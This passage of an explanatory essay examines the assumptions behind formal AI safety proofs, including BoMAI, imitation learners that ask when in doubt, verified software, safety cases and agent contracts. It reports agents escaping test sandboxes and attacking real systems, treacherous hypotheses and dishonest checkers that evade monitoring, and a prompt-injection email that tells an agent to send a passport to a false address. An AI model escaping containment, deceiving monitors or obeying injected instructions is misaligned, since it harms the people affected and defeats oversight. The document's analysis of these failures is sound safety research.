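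The objection was that the proof's main device would do nothing during any period that people care about, so anyone who cited the theorem as evidence about a real agent would be overstating it. The theorem itself still holds, because N is finite and the theorem is about the limit. Cohen conceded the point. He changed the prior in May 2019, and for publication he replaced it with the one that penalises memory. That version needs only two numbered assumptions and drops an "amnesia antechamber", which was meant to make the operator forget the episode on leaving. In the 2021 journal version, Cohen and colleagues also count a program's internal states as memory, so that a program cannot escape the penalty by storing information there. They thank Christiano and Wei Dai, another participant in the review, for their feedback.

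Dai won the largest prize, $120, for an objection about simulated aliens. Ordinary computers seem to need exponential time to simulate quantum physics, so a prior that penalises slow hypotheses would heavily penalise the true one. A simulated alien intelligence might do better by inventing shortcuts for predicting the operator. It would eventually make BoMAI print something that manipulated him.

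Cohen replied that if the aliens predict by some method A, then running A alone is faster than simulating aliens who run A and then betray the learner. Dai answered that the slower program might still have the shorter description, because it could take many bits to write down A directly but few to describe a simple world in which someone clever would have a reason to invent it. If β is close to one, the difference in speed hardly matters compared with the difference in description length.

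Dai objected to an assumption about which hypotheses the prior favours, and the published theorem only partly meets his objection. Under the theorem's definition, a hypothesis is not accurate if it will ever make a seriously false prediction, so the second assumption doesn't apply to aliens who haven't lied yet but will. BoMAI is guaranteed to drop them only after they have lied often enough to lose their lead. As one participant said, the theorem is consistent with the aliens causing trouble any finite number of times.

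David Krueger won $20 for questioning another of the original assumptions, that simulating what happens after an episode wastes computation. The operator thinks about the future while he is in the room, so a program that predicts him may have to simulate much of that future anyway. Cohen replied that the proof required only some of the work to be wasted. The published version drops this assumption, but one can raise a similar doubt about memory.

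Other critics questioned whether anyone could seal the room. Cohen had designed nested boxes of glass and concrete, separated by vacuums and surrounded by a metal cage that blocks radio signals. Explosives would destroy everything if air leaked in, and the operator would type by blocking laser beams. One critic replied that any proof that escape is impossible depends on a model of physics, and that a superintelligent system might understand physics better than its designers. The sealed room is part of the model rather than a numbered assumption, so a reader who checked only the numbered assumptions would miss it.

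Dai also thought that the original title, "Asymptotically Benign AGI", overstated the result. If BoMAI could get the maximum reward by manipulating the operator's mind, it would. It might also persuade him of a harmful but very convincing idea, which he would then spread after going home, even though BoMAI had no incentive to cause that. The theorem covers only effects that BoMAI has an incentive to cause. Dai suggested "unambitious", and Cohen changed the title. Cohen said he still suspected the agent was benign for its whole lifetime, but that the new title described what he had shown formally.

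### Safe in the limit

Suppose a learner has 1,000 bad hypotheses, each of which recommends a different disastrous action and predicts that it will turn out well. Whenever the learner acts on one of them, the prediction fails and the learner discards it. After at most 1,000 disasters the learner never causes another, so it is "safe in the limit", but this does not protect anyone from the earlier disasters.

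Christiano suspected that BoMAI's theorem was true because any hypothesis that wrongly predicts what happens loses probability, so BoMAI can act on such hypotheses only finitely many times. If so, the theorem would hold even without the special prior and the amnesia antechamber. He thought Cohen was aiming at something stronger than the theorem established, and he was not convinced that the design achieved it.

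Cohen replied that the typed number and the stored number never differ unless somebody tampers with the memory. BoMAI could therefore rule out the second hypothesis by trial and error only after it had tried tampering. His proof instead uses the prior to rule it out, so BoMAI's beliefs about tampering become benign "without ever being tested".

Cohen seems to be right about the memory cell, which was the problem he designed the prior to solve. Christiano's point still applies to every other hypothesis that BoMAI drops only for making mistakes, including Dai's aliens. The theorem sets no limit on how long BoMAI takes to become benign or how much harm it does before then. It also assumes that the episodes continue forever on a computer nobody has tampered with, which is a favourable assumption if one early mistake could end the experiment.

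The theorem doesn't supply a value for β either. A smaller β makes BoMAI more likely to end up benign, but it also penalizes more heavily the complicated hypotheses that BoMAI needs to be useful. Discussing the earlier prior, Dai asked whether any value was both safe and useful, and how anyone would find it when trial and error could be fatal. Cohen suggested starting from a very safe value and working upwards. Dai pointed out that without knowing how wide the safe range was, one could overshoot it.

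### An imitator that asks when in doubt

The second theorem, from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), limits the damage at every finite time and doesn't assume that bad hypotheses use more memory. Cohen's post announcing it, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (2021), refers to the worry that training may select a model with goals of its own, which behaves well only until it can do harm. The paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, studies a program that learns to act as a particular person, the demonstrator, would act. Earlier theorems about imitation let the learner start again after a failure, but in this paper it can't.

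The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by their current probability. It treats a hypothesis as plausible if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to that action. It asks the demonstrator to choose with the remaining probability.

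For example, suppose two plausible hypotheses remain about what a driver would do. One gives braking a probability of 0.7 and steering 0.3, and the other gives each 0.5. The imitator uses the lowest probability for each action, so it brakes with probability 0.5, steers with probability 0.3 and asks the driver with the remaining probability of 0.2. If a third plausible hypothesis gives accelerating into the traffic a probability of 1, the lowest probability for every action is zero and the imitator always asks. A treacherous hypothesis therefore can't cause a harmful action by itself, as long as the true hypothesis is on the plausible list and gives that action a probability of zero.

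Cohen and colleagues prove that the truth stays on the list forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is the prior of the true hypothesis. They also bound the number of queries indirectly. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step and A is the number of possible actions, then

expected total of θ³ over all time ≤ A × (24/w + 12)/α³

The total number of queries is finite, so they become rarer. But α must be smaller than w for the first result to be useful, so the bound grows at least as fast as the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness, and they don't know whether anyone can improve the bound.

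Their simulated example concerns a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It has 3^12, or 531,441, hypotheses about her, 17 possible actions, and an α of 10^−14. Over 20 runs, the imitator queried her about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left. If the hypotheses start with equal priors, the theorem's bound for this example is about 2 × 10^50, so the algorithm did far better than the proof guarantees.

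A further theorem bounds the probability of any bad event under the imitator in terms of its probability under the demonstrator. In the travel example, the bound is strong for things the demonstrator would never do. If a client insists on a Michelin star and the demonstrator always obliges, the imitator leaves out the star with probability at most α/w, or about five in a billion. The bound is very weak for things that are merely unlikely, because the same formula gives a value below one only if the demonstrator's probability of the event is less than one in 10^(10^16).

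### Objections to the imitation theorem

One commenter on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* offered a counterexample. Suppose there are 10^10 equally probable hypotheses, and all but the true one would have the imitator kill the demonstrator at the same moment. If α is 10^−4, the plausible list can hold only 10,000 hypotheses, the true one is very unlikely to be among them, and the demonstrator dies. This would be an internal objection if the example met the theorem's conditions, but w is 10^−10 here, so 1 − α/w is a large negative number and the theorem gives no guarantee. If α is 10^−11, every hypothesis makes the list, and the imitator queries the demonstrator instead of killing them. The commenter accepted this. The example still shows the danger of raising α to reduce the number of queries.

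One of the researchers who introduced the term "inner alignment" at first objected that the proof assumed away the whole problem by treating the trained model as a perfect Bayesian. The critic withdrew the objection after another participant explained that the Bayesian calculation represented the training process, which might well select a treacherous model. A doubt about realism remained, because the theorem requires a learner that tracks many hypotheses at once, while the usual training methods for neural networks search locally and end up with one.

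Others thought the post's title overstated the result. One said it was bad policy to present research as solving a major problem when it did so only in a very limited setting. Cohen told another commenter that he claimed a solution only in theory, for idealised Bayesian reasoning. That is accurate, but the title omits the qualification.

The theorem also assumes realizability, meaning that the demonstrator's exact way of choosing actions is among the hypotheses. The safety argument depends on this assumption because the true hypothesis blocks the others. If the list contains only approximations, they might all make the same mistake, and the imitator would make it without asking. A commenter raised this problem for collections of neural networks, which could share errors much like the AI judges that Hossain and colleagues tested. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible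 in many settings, since no computational model of a person will be exact. They suggest that the result may survive if the closest approximation also rarely causes disasters, but they have not proved it.

The theorem about bad events also makes two less obvious assumptions. The first is that an action has the same effect whether the person or the imitator chooses it. These are physically different events, and an attacker might exploit the difference. The second is that only the learner's outputs matter, so the theorem does not cover harm that a hypothesis causes through the physical side effects of running it on a computer.

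### The cost of asking

In his main objection, Christiano granted the proof and even the realizability assumption, but asked how many queries the imitator would need. He described a case in which the number must be very large.

Suppose a learner has N equally probable hypotheses, one of which is true, and N decisions to make. For one decision, the same catastrophic action is best according to every false hypothesis and wrong according to the true one. For each of the others, the correct action is best according to every hypothesis except one, which is false and different each time. The learner always sees one hypothesis that differs from the rest, and it can find out whether that one is right only by asking. It therefore asks N times. The true hypothesis has a prior probability of 1/N, so the number of queries is one divided by that prior.

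Cohen agreed with the conclusion but observed that the decisions are not quite alike, because each answer rules out some bad hypotheses. Christiano thought the true prior for a human demonstrator was probably below 2^−(10^14). One divided by that number has about 30 trillion digits. A guarantee that depends on a person answering so many questions rests on an unrealistic assumption about the person, even if the proof doesn't state it.

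Cohen called the example preposterous as a picture of the real world, because most wrong hypotheses are wrong about ordinary things. He expected that if the learner first observed a paragraph of text, at least half of the hypotheses with higher priors than the truth would have predicted something else. If every answer rules out half of the remaining competitors, the number of queries grows only with the logarithm of 1/w. For Christiano's figure, that is 10^14 queries instead of 2^(10^14), and a long answer could rule out far more than half. Christiano accepted that this might happen for a while, but said that if safety depends on it, it should be part of the theorem. The halving would also stop once the remaining hypotheses were all competent and differed only in when they would give deliberately false answers.

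Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm with a better bound. It assumes a known lower limit δ on the prior of the true hypothesis and a known upper limit ε on the combined prior of all the malign ones. In the simplest version there are two actions, 0 and 1, and every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty. At each step the learner discards the hypotheses that have made a mistake and adds up the priors of the rest, getting p₀ for those that predict 0 and p₁ for those that predict 1. It chooses 0 if p₀ is greater than p₁ + ε, or if no remaining hypothesis predicts 1. It chooses 1 if the same holds with the actions swapped, and otherwise it asks.

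If p₀ exceeds p₁ by more than ε, action 0 would win even without the malign hypotheses, so they can't have swung the vote. Kosoy assumes that a learner without malign hypotheses would be safe. When the learner does ask, the two sides are within ε of each other, so the answer eliminates about half of the remaining total. After roughly log₂(1/ε) such queries, the total has fallen to about ε. From then on each answer eliminates at least one hypothesis with a prior of δ or more, so at most about ε/δ further queries are possible. Altogether:

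number of queries ≈ log₂(1/ε) + ε/δ

If ε is 0.01 and δ is 0.000001, the first term is about 7 and the second is 10,000. Christiano's example would allow up to 1/δ queries, or a million, so knowing that malign hypotheses make up at most 1% of the prior reduces the number about a hundredfold. Christiano agreed that this settled the question for people who behave predictably. For people who act partly at random, he expected the number of queries to grow as (ε/δ)², which is 100 million here. That is large but far smaller than (1/δ)⁴, the power in the published bound, which is 10^24.

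His objection had therefore led to a better result, though only in outline and with an extra assumption. Kosoy's algorithm needs a limit on the malign hypotheses, which Cohen and his co-authors' theorem does not, and Christiano doubted that the limit would be small enough. He thought there was a significant chance that ε/δ was 2^100 or more. Answering 2^100 queries at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

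Christiano reasoned that if an accurate model of a person takes a trillion bits to describe, it would not be surprising if the honest version took 100 bits more than some treacherous one. Cohen thought the honest version should be shorter, because a treacherous model has to work out the truth and also decide when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program can take longer to describe than the whole, since a short program might compute a long one and then run it. Cohen also argued that a single treacherous hypothesis uses up only one query, however probable it is, because the learner discards it after its first lie. Christiano answered that if one treacherous program is 100 bits shorter than the honest one, adding useless bits to it gives about 2^100 variants that are still no longer than the honest program, and each can lie at a different time.

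Kosoy was more hopeful that a better prior could keep the ratio down. Part of a hypothesis's description specifies where in the universe the learner's observations come from. Simulated attackers can save bits on this part because they would target the places where predictions matter most. Kosoy proposed a prior that allows every hypothesis a large fixed budget for this part, so that attackers gain nothing by shortening it. Christiano was wary because any remaining flaw in the prior could give attackers a new advantage.

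He also questioned her assumption that asking is always safe, as she had said people should. If many AI systems stopped to ask at the same moment, the pause could be dangerous. And a learner that runs all its plausible hypotheses instead of one might need ε/δ times as much computing for every decision.

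## Checking a proof's assumptions in a deployed system

For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems with machine-checked proofs. In each system, several servers hold copies of the same data and follow a protocol that keeps the copies consistent. The researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that the proofs covered.

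Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the unproved code that connects the proved code to the network and the disk. For example, Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or repeat messages. Suppose one user stores "NA" and then replaces it with "Request". A second user sees the request and posts a reply. If the network delivers the "NA" message again, the server puts "NA" back, and a third user sees a reply to a request that isn't there. The proof rules out this kind of confusion only on a network that never repeats a message.

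Two more bugs were in specifications, the formal statements of what a system should do. IronFleet's specification did not require a server to carry out each request only once. The server did this anyway, but when Fonseca and colleagues disabled the safeguard against repeats by changing seven lines of code, the verifier still accepted the program. IronFleet's developers answered that their definition of correctness had never included this requirement.

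The last three bugs were in the verification tools. IronFleet's build tool reported success whenever the prover (the program that does the checking) crashed, even if the code asserted something false. The prover that came with IronFleet did crash, because its package included incompatible libraries.

The proofs were still worth having. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used systems that had no proofs and found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. The bugs in the proved systems were mostly in a few hundred lines of code where proved and unproved parts meet, so a tester knew where to look. A toolkit that repeated messages, interrupted disk writes and deliberately broke programs to test whether the verifier detected the errors could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The three proved systems were research prototypes, so the numbers may not apply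 to commercial software.

Also in 2017, security researchers found a serious flaw in WPA2, the standard that protected nearly all Wi-Fi networks. The flaw was in the handshake, the exchange of messages by which a device and a network agree on an encryption key. Other researchers had proved the handshake secure in 2005, and in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) the cryptographer Matthew Green asks how it could have had this flaw despite the proof. Unlike the original argument for OAEP, the proof had no gap. It showed that the key stays secret and that nobody can forge the handshake's messages, both of which are still true. But its model left out how a device uses the key afterwards. The encryption method had its own security proof, and the flaw arose from how the handshake and the encryption interacted.

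Manufacturers patched the flaw, but for some time nobody had a formal argument that the patches worked. *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2* (Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger, 2020) provided the first one. Its model combined the handshake, the encryption and several other mechanisms, and was the first detailed enough to reveal the original flaw.

AI systems have also made it much easier to look for failures outside a proof. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test of a file-compression program that had a correctness proof in Lean. With help from the AI model Claude, the tester ran the program 105 million times on unusual inputs. The tester found no memory errors in the program's own code, but found two bugs outside what the proofs covered, one of them in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. Attackers can run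 the same kind of search, so designers can no longer count on a proof's false assumptions going unnoticed.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to extend proofs from software to the effects of AI systems on the world. The most ambitious proposal is Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro's *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), whose subtitle calls such systems the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They imagine terrorists who use AI to design a virus, have a laboratory make it and spread it with drones. Under their proposal, the design software, the computer chips, the laboratory's machines and the drones would each run only with a proof of safety, so the plot could fail at any stage. They argue that no AI system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible.

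Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general framework in 2024. It adds two components to the world model described earlier, a safety specification that defines acceptable effects and a verifier that produces a proof that the system meets the specification relative to that model. In one of their examples, the aim is to prove that the risk of someone misusing a DNA synthesis machine stays below a cautiously chosen bound.

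Later in 2024, Andrew Dickson objected that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. He gave the example of the rover that landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to show that part of the landing system's design was free of errors for every permitted input, but the landing could still have failed because of a defective transistor or for many other reasons. Dickson cited figures showing that about half of all Mars missions have failed and that software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If those figures are right, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

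He also argued that the threats people worry about most are too complex to model. Predicting exactly what a new virus would do to a person, he said, would require simulating the virus and the whole body for years. In 2022 a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. He added that a proof that a drone cannot crash would be worth a lot of money, so if such proofs were practical, somebody would already be selling them.

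Defenders replied that Dickson had merged different proposals, which seems fair. He says the whole field hopes to prove that failures will never happen, but his evidence comes from Tegmark and Omohundro. Dalrymple and colleagues ask only for a bound relative to a model, which they grant may be wrong. Dickson's point about symbols is true of every theorem about a real system, including those engineers rely on, so it can't be a reason to reject all such theorems.

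A second reply was that engineers can design a system so that a proof about it is feasible, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe later. For example, proving that a DNA synthesis machine makes only sequences on an approved list does not require a model of the human body. Biologists would have to justify the list, but assessing a few sequences is much easier than assessing every possible one. The drawback is that the machine will refuse many harmless orders.

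The reply is weaker, and Dickson's objection still seems strong, when an AI system has to deal with people in open-ended ways. His other example is a chatbot whose answers might spread disinformation. Restricting it to a list of approved answers would make it nearly useless, and whether an answer does harm depends on who reads it and what they do next.

The largest programme of this kind, Safeguarded AI, has since moved towards software. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million into the programme, which Dalrymple directed. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work in places like power grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that checks such guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple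 says he cancelled a plan to fund specialised AI models for writing the proofs because general-purpose models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

Nora Ammann, who succeeded him as director, published a new plan in May 2026. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI* that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme has moved £18 million from training models to building verification tools and now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency also dropped a planned funding round for physical applications because companies had made powerful AI openly available sooner than it expected. Teams already working on physical systems will finish their projects. The new funding has one track for people who build and verify critical software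 and another for people who try to break it.

ARIA mainly gave up a political assumption, that governments and companies would wait for guarantees before releasing powerful systems. None of this shows that the mathematics failed. But the change moves the programme towards problems where Dickson's objection is weakest. A verified firewall, one of Dalrymple's suggestions, handles messages made of bits, which its designers can describe exactly.

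### Assumptions that papers leave unstated

Engineers have proved many theorems about cyber-physical systems, which are machines with computers inside, such as cars, drones and robots. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, surveyed 104 papers on these systems published from 2014 to 2024. They marked every passage that stated a guarantee or a condition for one, labelled the passages, and merged or split the labels until they fitted new papers without further changes. This produced 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions.

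They distinguish an abstract guarantee, which is about a model, from an operational guarantee, which is about the real system in its surroundings. An assumption connects the two:

(the model has the property) and (the assumptions hold) ⇒ (the real system has the property)

Of the labels Li and colleagues gave to assumptions, 53.8% concern modelling, such as how the mathematics simplifies the machine. Only 8.5% concern sensing and perception, which cover what the system can measure and how well it interprets the measurements. Perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees, the most common kind, than of those behind performance guarantees. Li and colleagues had expected perception to feature heavily in safety guarantees, since a car that misses an obstacle may hit it. They conclude that papers often leave the connection between perception and safety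 implicit. Papers also rarely stated assumptions about neural networks, although many of these systems use them.

A simple theorem about braking shows what can go missing. A car travelling at speed v reacts after a delay t and then slows at a constant rate a, so it stops within a distance of

vt + v²/(2a)

At 10 metres per second, with a delay of half a second and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is 5 + 10 = 15 metres. One can therefore prove that the car never hits a stationary pedestrian who is more than 15 metres ahead when its computer registers them. Reporting this as a proof that the car never hits a pedestrian it has 15 metres to avoid would add the assumption that the camera notices every pedestrian at that distance. The formula has no term for the camera.

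Li and colleagues left work on security and on people who interact with these systems out of their survey, and they note that some authors may have included perception in a broader model without mentioning it. Even then, an engineer who wants to use one of these theorems cannot test an assumption that the paper does not state.

### Enforcing, monitoring, testing and believing

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests of their hacking ability. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic criticised the models for discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. Nobody had offered a proof that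 these tests were safe, but such a proof would almost certainly have assumed that they were cut off from the internet.

That assumption was only a belief unless people did something to support it. They could have enforced it by running the tests on machines with no outside connection, monitored it with an alarm for any traffic leaving the test, or tested it beforehand by trying to open a public website from inside.

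The assumptions behind the three checkers' failure rate of 0.000298 need different kinds of support:

| Assumption | Available support |
|---|---|
| The system performs the action that the checkers saw | Enforce: store the approved action and let the system run nothing else |
| The votes reach the count unaltered, and the count is correct | Enforce: sign the votes and prove the counting program correct |
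| Each checker approves 1% of bad actions | Test before use, then monitor |
| The checkers' errors are independent | Test before use, then monitor |
| "Bad" in the model means what the designers mean | Believe, after people have reviewed the definition |
| No checker wants a bad action approved | Mostly believe |

Enforcing an assumption gives it the strongest support because enforcement makes it true. The proof then depends on the enforcing mechanism working, but this is often easier to check than the original assumption. For example, a program that compares two votes with a third is short enough for people to prove correct, unlike a large neural network.

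To monitor an error rate, a designer can mix known bad actions in with the real ones. Out of 300 planted actions, a checker with an error rate of 0.01 should approve about three. If it approves 15, its error rate has probably risen to about 0.05, and the designer can take the checker out of service. A designer can also monitor the whole mathematical model of the environment. Ammann's plan includes software that compares this model with incoming observations and warns people when they disagree. But an alarm is useful only if somebody has time to act on it, so a monitor that detects an irreversible failure as it happens does not support the guarantee.

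Testing supports an assumption only for conditions like those of the test, so it provides little evidence that a checker is honest. An adversarial checker can vote honestly throughout a trial and reject any action it recognises as planted. Researchers may find better evidence, for instance by examining a model's internal workings. Until they do, a designer who can't establish that a checker is honest should look for a guarantee that doesn't assume honesty.

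Some assumptions always rest on belief alone. No experiment can show that a definition of "bad" covers everything people would object to if they thought about it, though reviewers can make this more plausible by searching for cases the definition misses. Since any doubt about the assumptions adds to the bound on the probability of failure, a designer should at least know which ones can't be tested.

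### Contracts between components

Engineers often divide the work of supporting assumptions among a system's components. An assume-guarantee contract states what a component requires and what it provides when those requirements are met. Suppose the car's camera module guarantees that it will report every pedestrian within 20 metres, assuming daylight and a clean lens. The braking module assumes that pedestrians are reported at 15 metres or more and guarantees that the car will stop in time. The two contracts are compatible because the camera reports pedestrians at a greater distance than the brakes need.

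If the manufacturer switches to a cheaper camera with a range of 12 metres, the contracts are no longer compatible, and an engineer can see this before anyone drives the car. Setting the stopping distance to 12 metres and solving for v shows that the car would have to stay below about 8.7 metres per second. A contract therefore helps with the kind of failure that affected Wi-Fi, where each part had a proof but nobody had checked that the parts worked together, but only if someone has written the relevant condition into the contract.

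*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to AI agents built on language models. In its example, a carer asks a robot to visit Rooms 12, 15 and 18, check on the residents and bring water if anyone needs it. The first layer checks whether the robot's plan matches the request and the care home's rules. The second checks whether engineers certified the robot for the current conditions. This layer cancels the visit to Room 15, where a medical procedure is under way, and sets a speed limit in a dimly lit corridor. The third controls the robot's movements. Each layer's guarantee supplies the assumption the next layer needs.

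The guarantees are probabilities. If the first layer succeeds with probability 0.99, the second succeeds with probability 0.99 when the first has, and the third does so when the first two have, then all three succeed with probability

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.970

This calculation does not assume that the layers fail independently, but it does require measuring the second and third figures in the conditions that the earlier layers leave behind. Bensalem and colleagues list this measurement among the unsolved problems, because an agent's successive actions are not separate random trials. They also claim that no design with fewer than three layers can be adequate. This does not rule out a single-component design, because they count one component that carries out all three checks at the right times as having three layers.

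Every chain of contracts ends in an assumption that no component guarantees, such as that there is daylight or that the carer is honest. The chain can also begin with a component whose guarantees nobody has reason to trust. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) handles this second problem by requiring no guarantees from the AI agent.

In their scheme, every action the agent proposes must come with a machine-checkable proof that the action keeps to an agreed contract, whatever happens in response. The agent can reach the outside world only through a program called the Airlock, which checks each proof and carries out the action only if the proof is correct.

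The main example is a family that hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros, allows the agent to send a passport only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. Suppose the agent has already spent 900 euros and wants to book a room for 1,100. The total will be 2,000 euros if the hotel accepts and 900 if it refuses. Both are within the limit, so a proof exists. No proof exists for a room at 1,101 euros, so the Airlock refuses the booking.

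Spending starts at zero, and no action that the Airlock accepts can take it over the budget, so it stays within the budget however many actions the trip involves. Programmers call a property like this an invariant, and proofs about software commonly use one to cover endless possible runs without examining each one.

The argument holds whatever the agent's goals are. In the example, the agent first tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The Airlock rejects the booking because the hotel has no rating. The agent asks for a rating, gets a 5, asks again and gets the same answer. Later it reads a malicious email that tells it to send the passport to a false address. The Airlock rejects the agent's attempt to do so, without needing to detect that the email was a trick. Ciliberto and colleagues have proved in Lean that the contract holds for every agent, including a malicious one.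 They have therefore replaced a favourable assumption about the agent with the most conservative one possible.

The remaining assumptions concern the Airlock, the proof checker, the contract and the tools. If a hotel can charge the family's card more than the booking tool's description allows, the family may pay over 2,000 euros even if every proof is correct. The ratings come from an AI model that both parties choose in advance, and its verdict counts as the truth, so a hotel might get an 8 by doctoring its photographs. Ciliberto and colleagues want the parties to record each assumption and who is responsible for it. Engineers can also check these assumptions once and rely on them for every agent that later uses the same tools, which they could not do with an assumption about one agent's honesty.

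The method suits tasks whose limits people can write down precisely, such as payments and access to documents. It would be less useful for an agent that gives advice, because any harm comes from what people do after reading the advice.

### Four conditions behind any safety proof

Suppose that someone has proved a system safe and a computer has accepted the proof. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, list four conditions that must also hold before anyone can conclude that the deployed system is safe:

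1. The proof checker accepts only real proofs.
2. The mathematical theory in which the proof is written is consistent, meaning that it does not contain a contradiction.
3. The formal definition of safety matches what people mean by it.
4. The model matches the deployed system, which can do nothing that the model cannot.

The first condition has failed in practice. Kang and Kim report that in 2026 Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that a researcher had found with the help of an OpenAI model. A later version fixed three more problems, one of which an OpenAI agent had turned into two different "proofs" of a false statement. Independent checkers, like those used on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, reduce this risk.

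The second condition causes less concern. A safety proof requires the theory to be consistent, but does not require everything the theory proves to be true. Suppose the theory proved that an unsafe system was safe. Some input would make that system fail after a finite number of steps. Those steps can be carried out within the theory, so the theory would also prove that the system fails, and would therefore be inconsistent. A consistent theory strong enough for this work cannot prove its own consistency. But mathematicians have used the standard theories for about a century, and every proof in the same theory relies on the same assumption.

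IronFleet's specification is an example of a dispute over the third condition. Kang and Kim illustrate the fourth with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents left a supposedly isolated test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The only component of the test environment with internet access, which was limited, was a registry from which the agents could download software packages. The people who validated the environment had treated the registry only as a way to fetch packages, but the agents found that they could also make it send requests to other servers. A proof that made the same assumption about the registry could have been valid without preventing the escape.

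Kang and Kim observe that many proofs can share the first three conditions, but engineers have to check the fourth again for every system they deploy. An adversary makes this harder by looking for anything the real system can do that the model can't. This agrees with Fonseca and colleagues, who found nine years earlier that most of the bugs were in the code connecting proved software to everything else.

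The list is useful but doesn't cover everything that can go wrong. Its fourth condition includes every assumption about the three checkers except the definition of "bad". These assumptions range from honest checkers to an accurate count and need quite different kinds of evidence, so somebody still has to break the condition down for the system at hand.

### Safety cases and conditions of use

Engineers in aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries often check a proof's assumptions in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A formal result can be one part of the argument. Other parts support its assumptions with test results, inspections or further proofs.

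Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, propose that a safety case should list its "felicitous falsehoods" (the philosopher Catherine Elgin's term for useful but untrue simplifications) and show that each is true enough for the decision at hand. The assumption that the three checkers have equal error rates would pass this test easily, but the assumption that their errors are independent would not. Barrett and colleagues also require a description of the system in the setting where it will run, because an assumption that is true enough there can be badly wrong elsewhere.

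Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent but fears the agent might secretly work against it. Searching for false but useful assumptions led them to change both the safety argument and the design of the system. They also found that such a company would benefit from a safety case for the AI model itself, which it could include in its own safety case, but that leading AI developers do not currently supply these to customers. They played the roles in the example themselves, and have not yet tried their tests of whether a real decision-maker understands the argument.

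A safety case can state its conditions of use. For the three checkers, these might include the exact versions of the models, the kinds of action they may judge, and the highest rate of joint errors at which the argument still holds. They could also require someone to repeat the tests whenever a developer updates a model, and to suspend the committee if the planted bad actions reveal a higher error rate. If the conditions didn't specify the model versions, a company could replace one checker with a second copy of another and still cite the old figure. Ammann notes a related problem when one organisation passes a proof to another, because the recipient needs some reason to believe that the proof concerns the system it has received. Software engineers can partly solve this by attaching a digital fingerprint of the verified program, so that anyone can detect a substitution. Even if the fingerprint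 of a model or program matches, the people, attackers and machines around it may not be the ones that the safety case describes.

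## When an unrealistic assumption justifies rejecting a result

A safety case concerns one system in one setting. An engineer can therefore throw a formal result out of the case and still teach it, or try to prove a better version. People who say that they reject a result might mean any of four things:

1. They deny that it is a theorem.
2. They will not accept it as a ground for deploying a system.
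3. They will not let it guide research.
4. They will not publish it.

Only an invalid proof is a reason to deny that a result is a theorem. It is a theorem that the three checkers approve a bad action with probability 0.000298 if the assumptions hold, and it would still be a theorem if every checker ever built were dishonest. An unrealistic assumption is at most a reason not to use the theorem for some purpose, and the strength of that reason depends on the purpose.

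Referees for scientific publications are fairly tolerant of unrealistic assumptions. AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, told its referees in 2024 that incorrect claims or methods are the primary reasons for rejecting a paper. Referees could count assumptions against a theorem's soundness only if the assumptions were "very unrealistic" and much stronger than those in similar work, and they had to explain why in detail. They were to put lesser doubts under additional comments. The guidelines also warned that new kinds of work are easy to criticise because their assumptions are not yet widely accepted.

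This standard compares a paper with other papers. If everyone who writes about committees of checkers assumes the checkers are honest, a new paper that assumes the same will pass. That is reasonable for a conference, because later authors can relax the assumption, but it makes publication weak evidence that the assumption is true of any real committee.

The *Acceptance Criteria* of *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) put most weight on whether the evidence supports the claims. Authors can close a gap between the two by finding more evidence or by claiming less. An author who claims only that a result holds under its stated assumptions has no gap of this kind to close. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR) also asks for a discussion of a theoretical result's practical utility, which would have to say something about where the assumptions hold.

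### The argument against assuming honesty

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to run its servers, with the three checkers voting on each command, and cites the figure of 0.000298. A critic could argue as follows:

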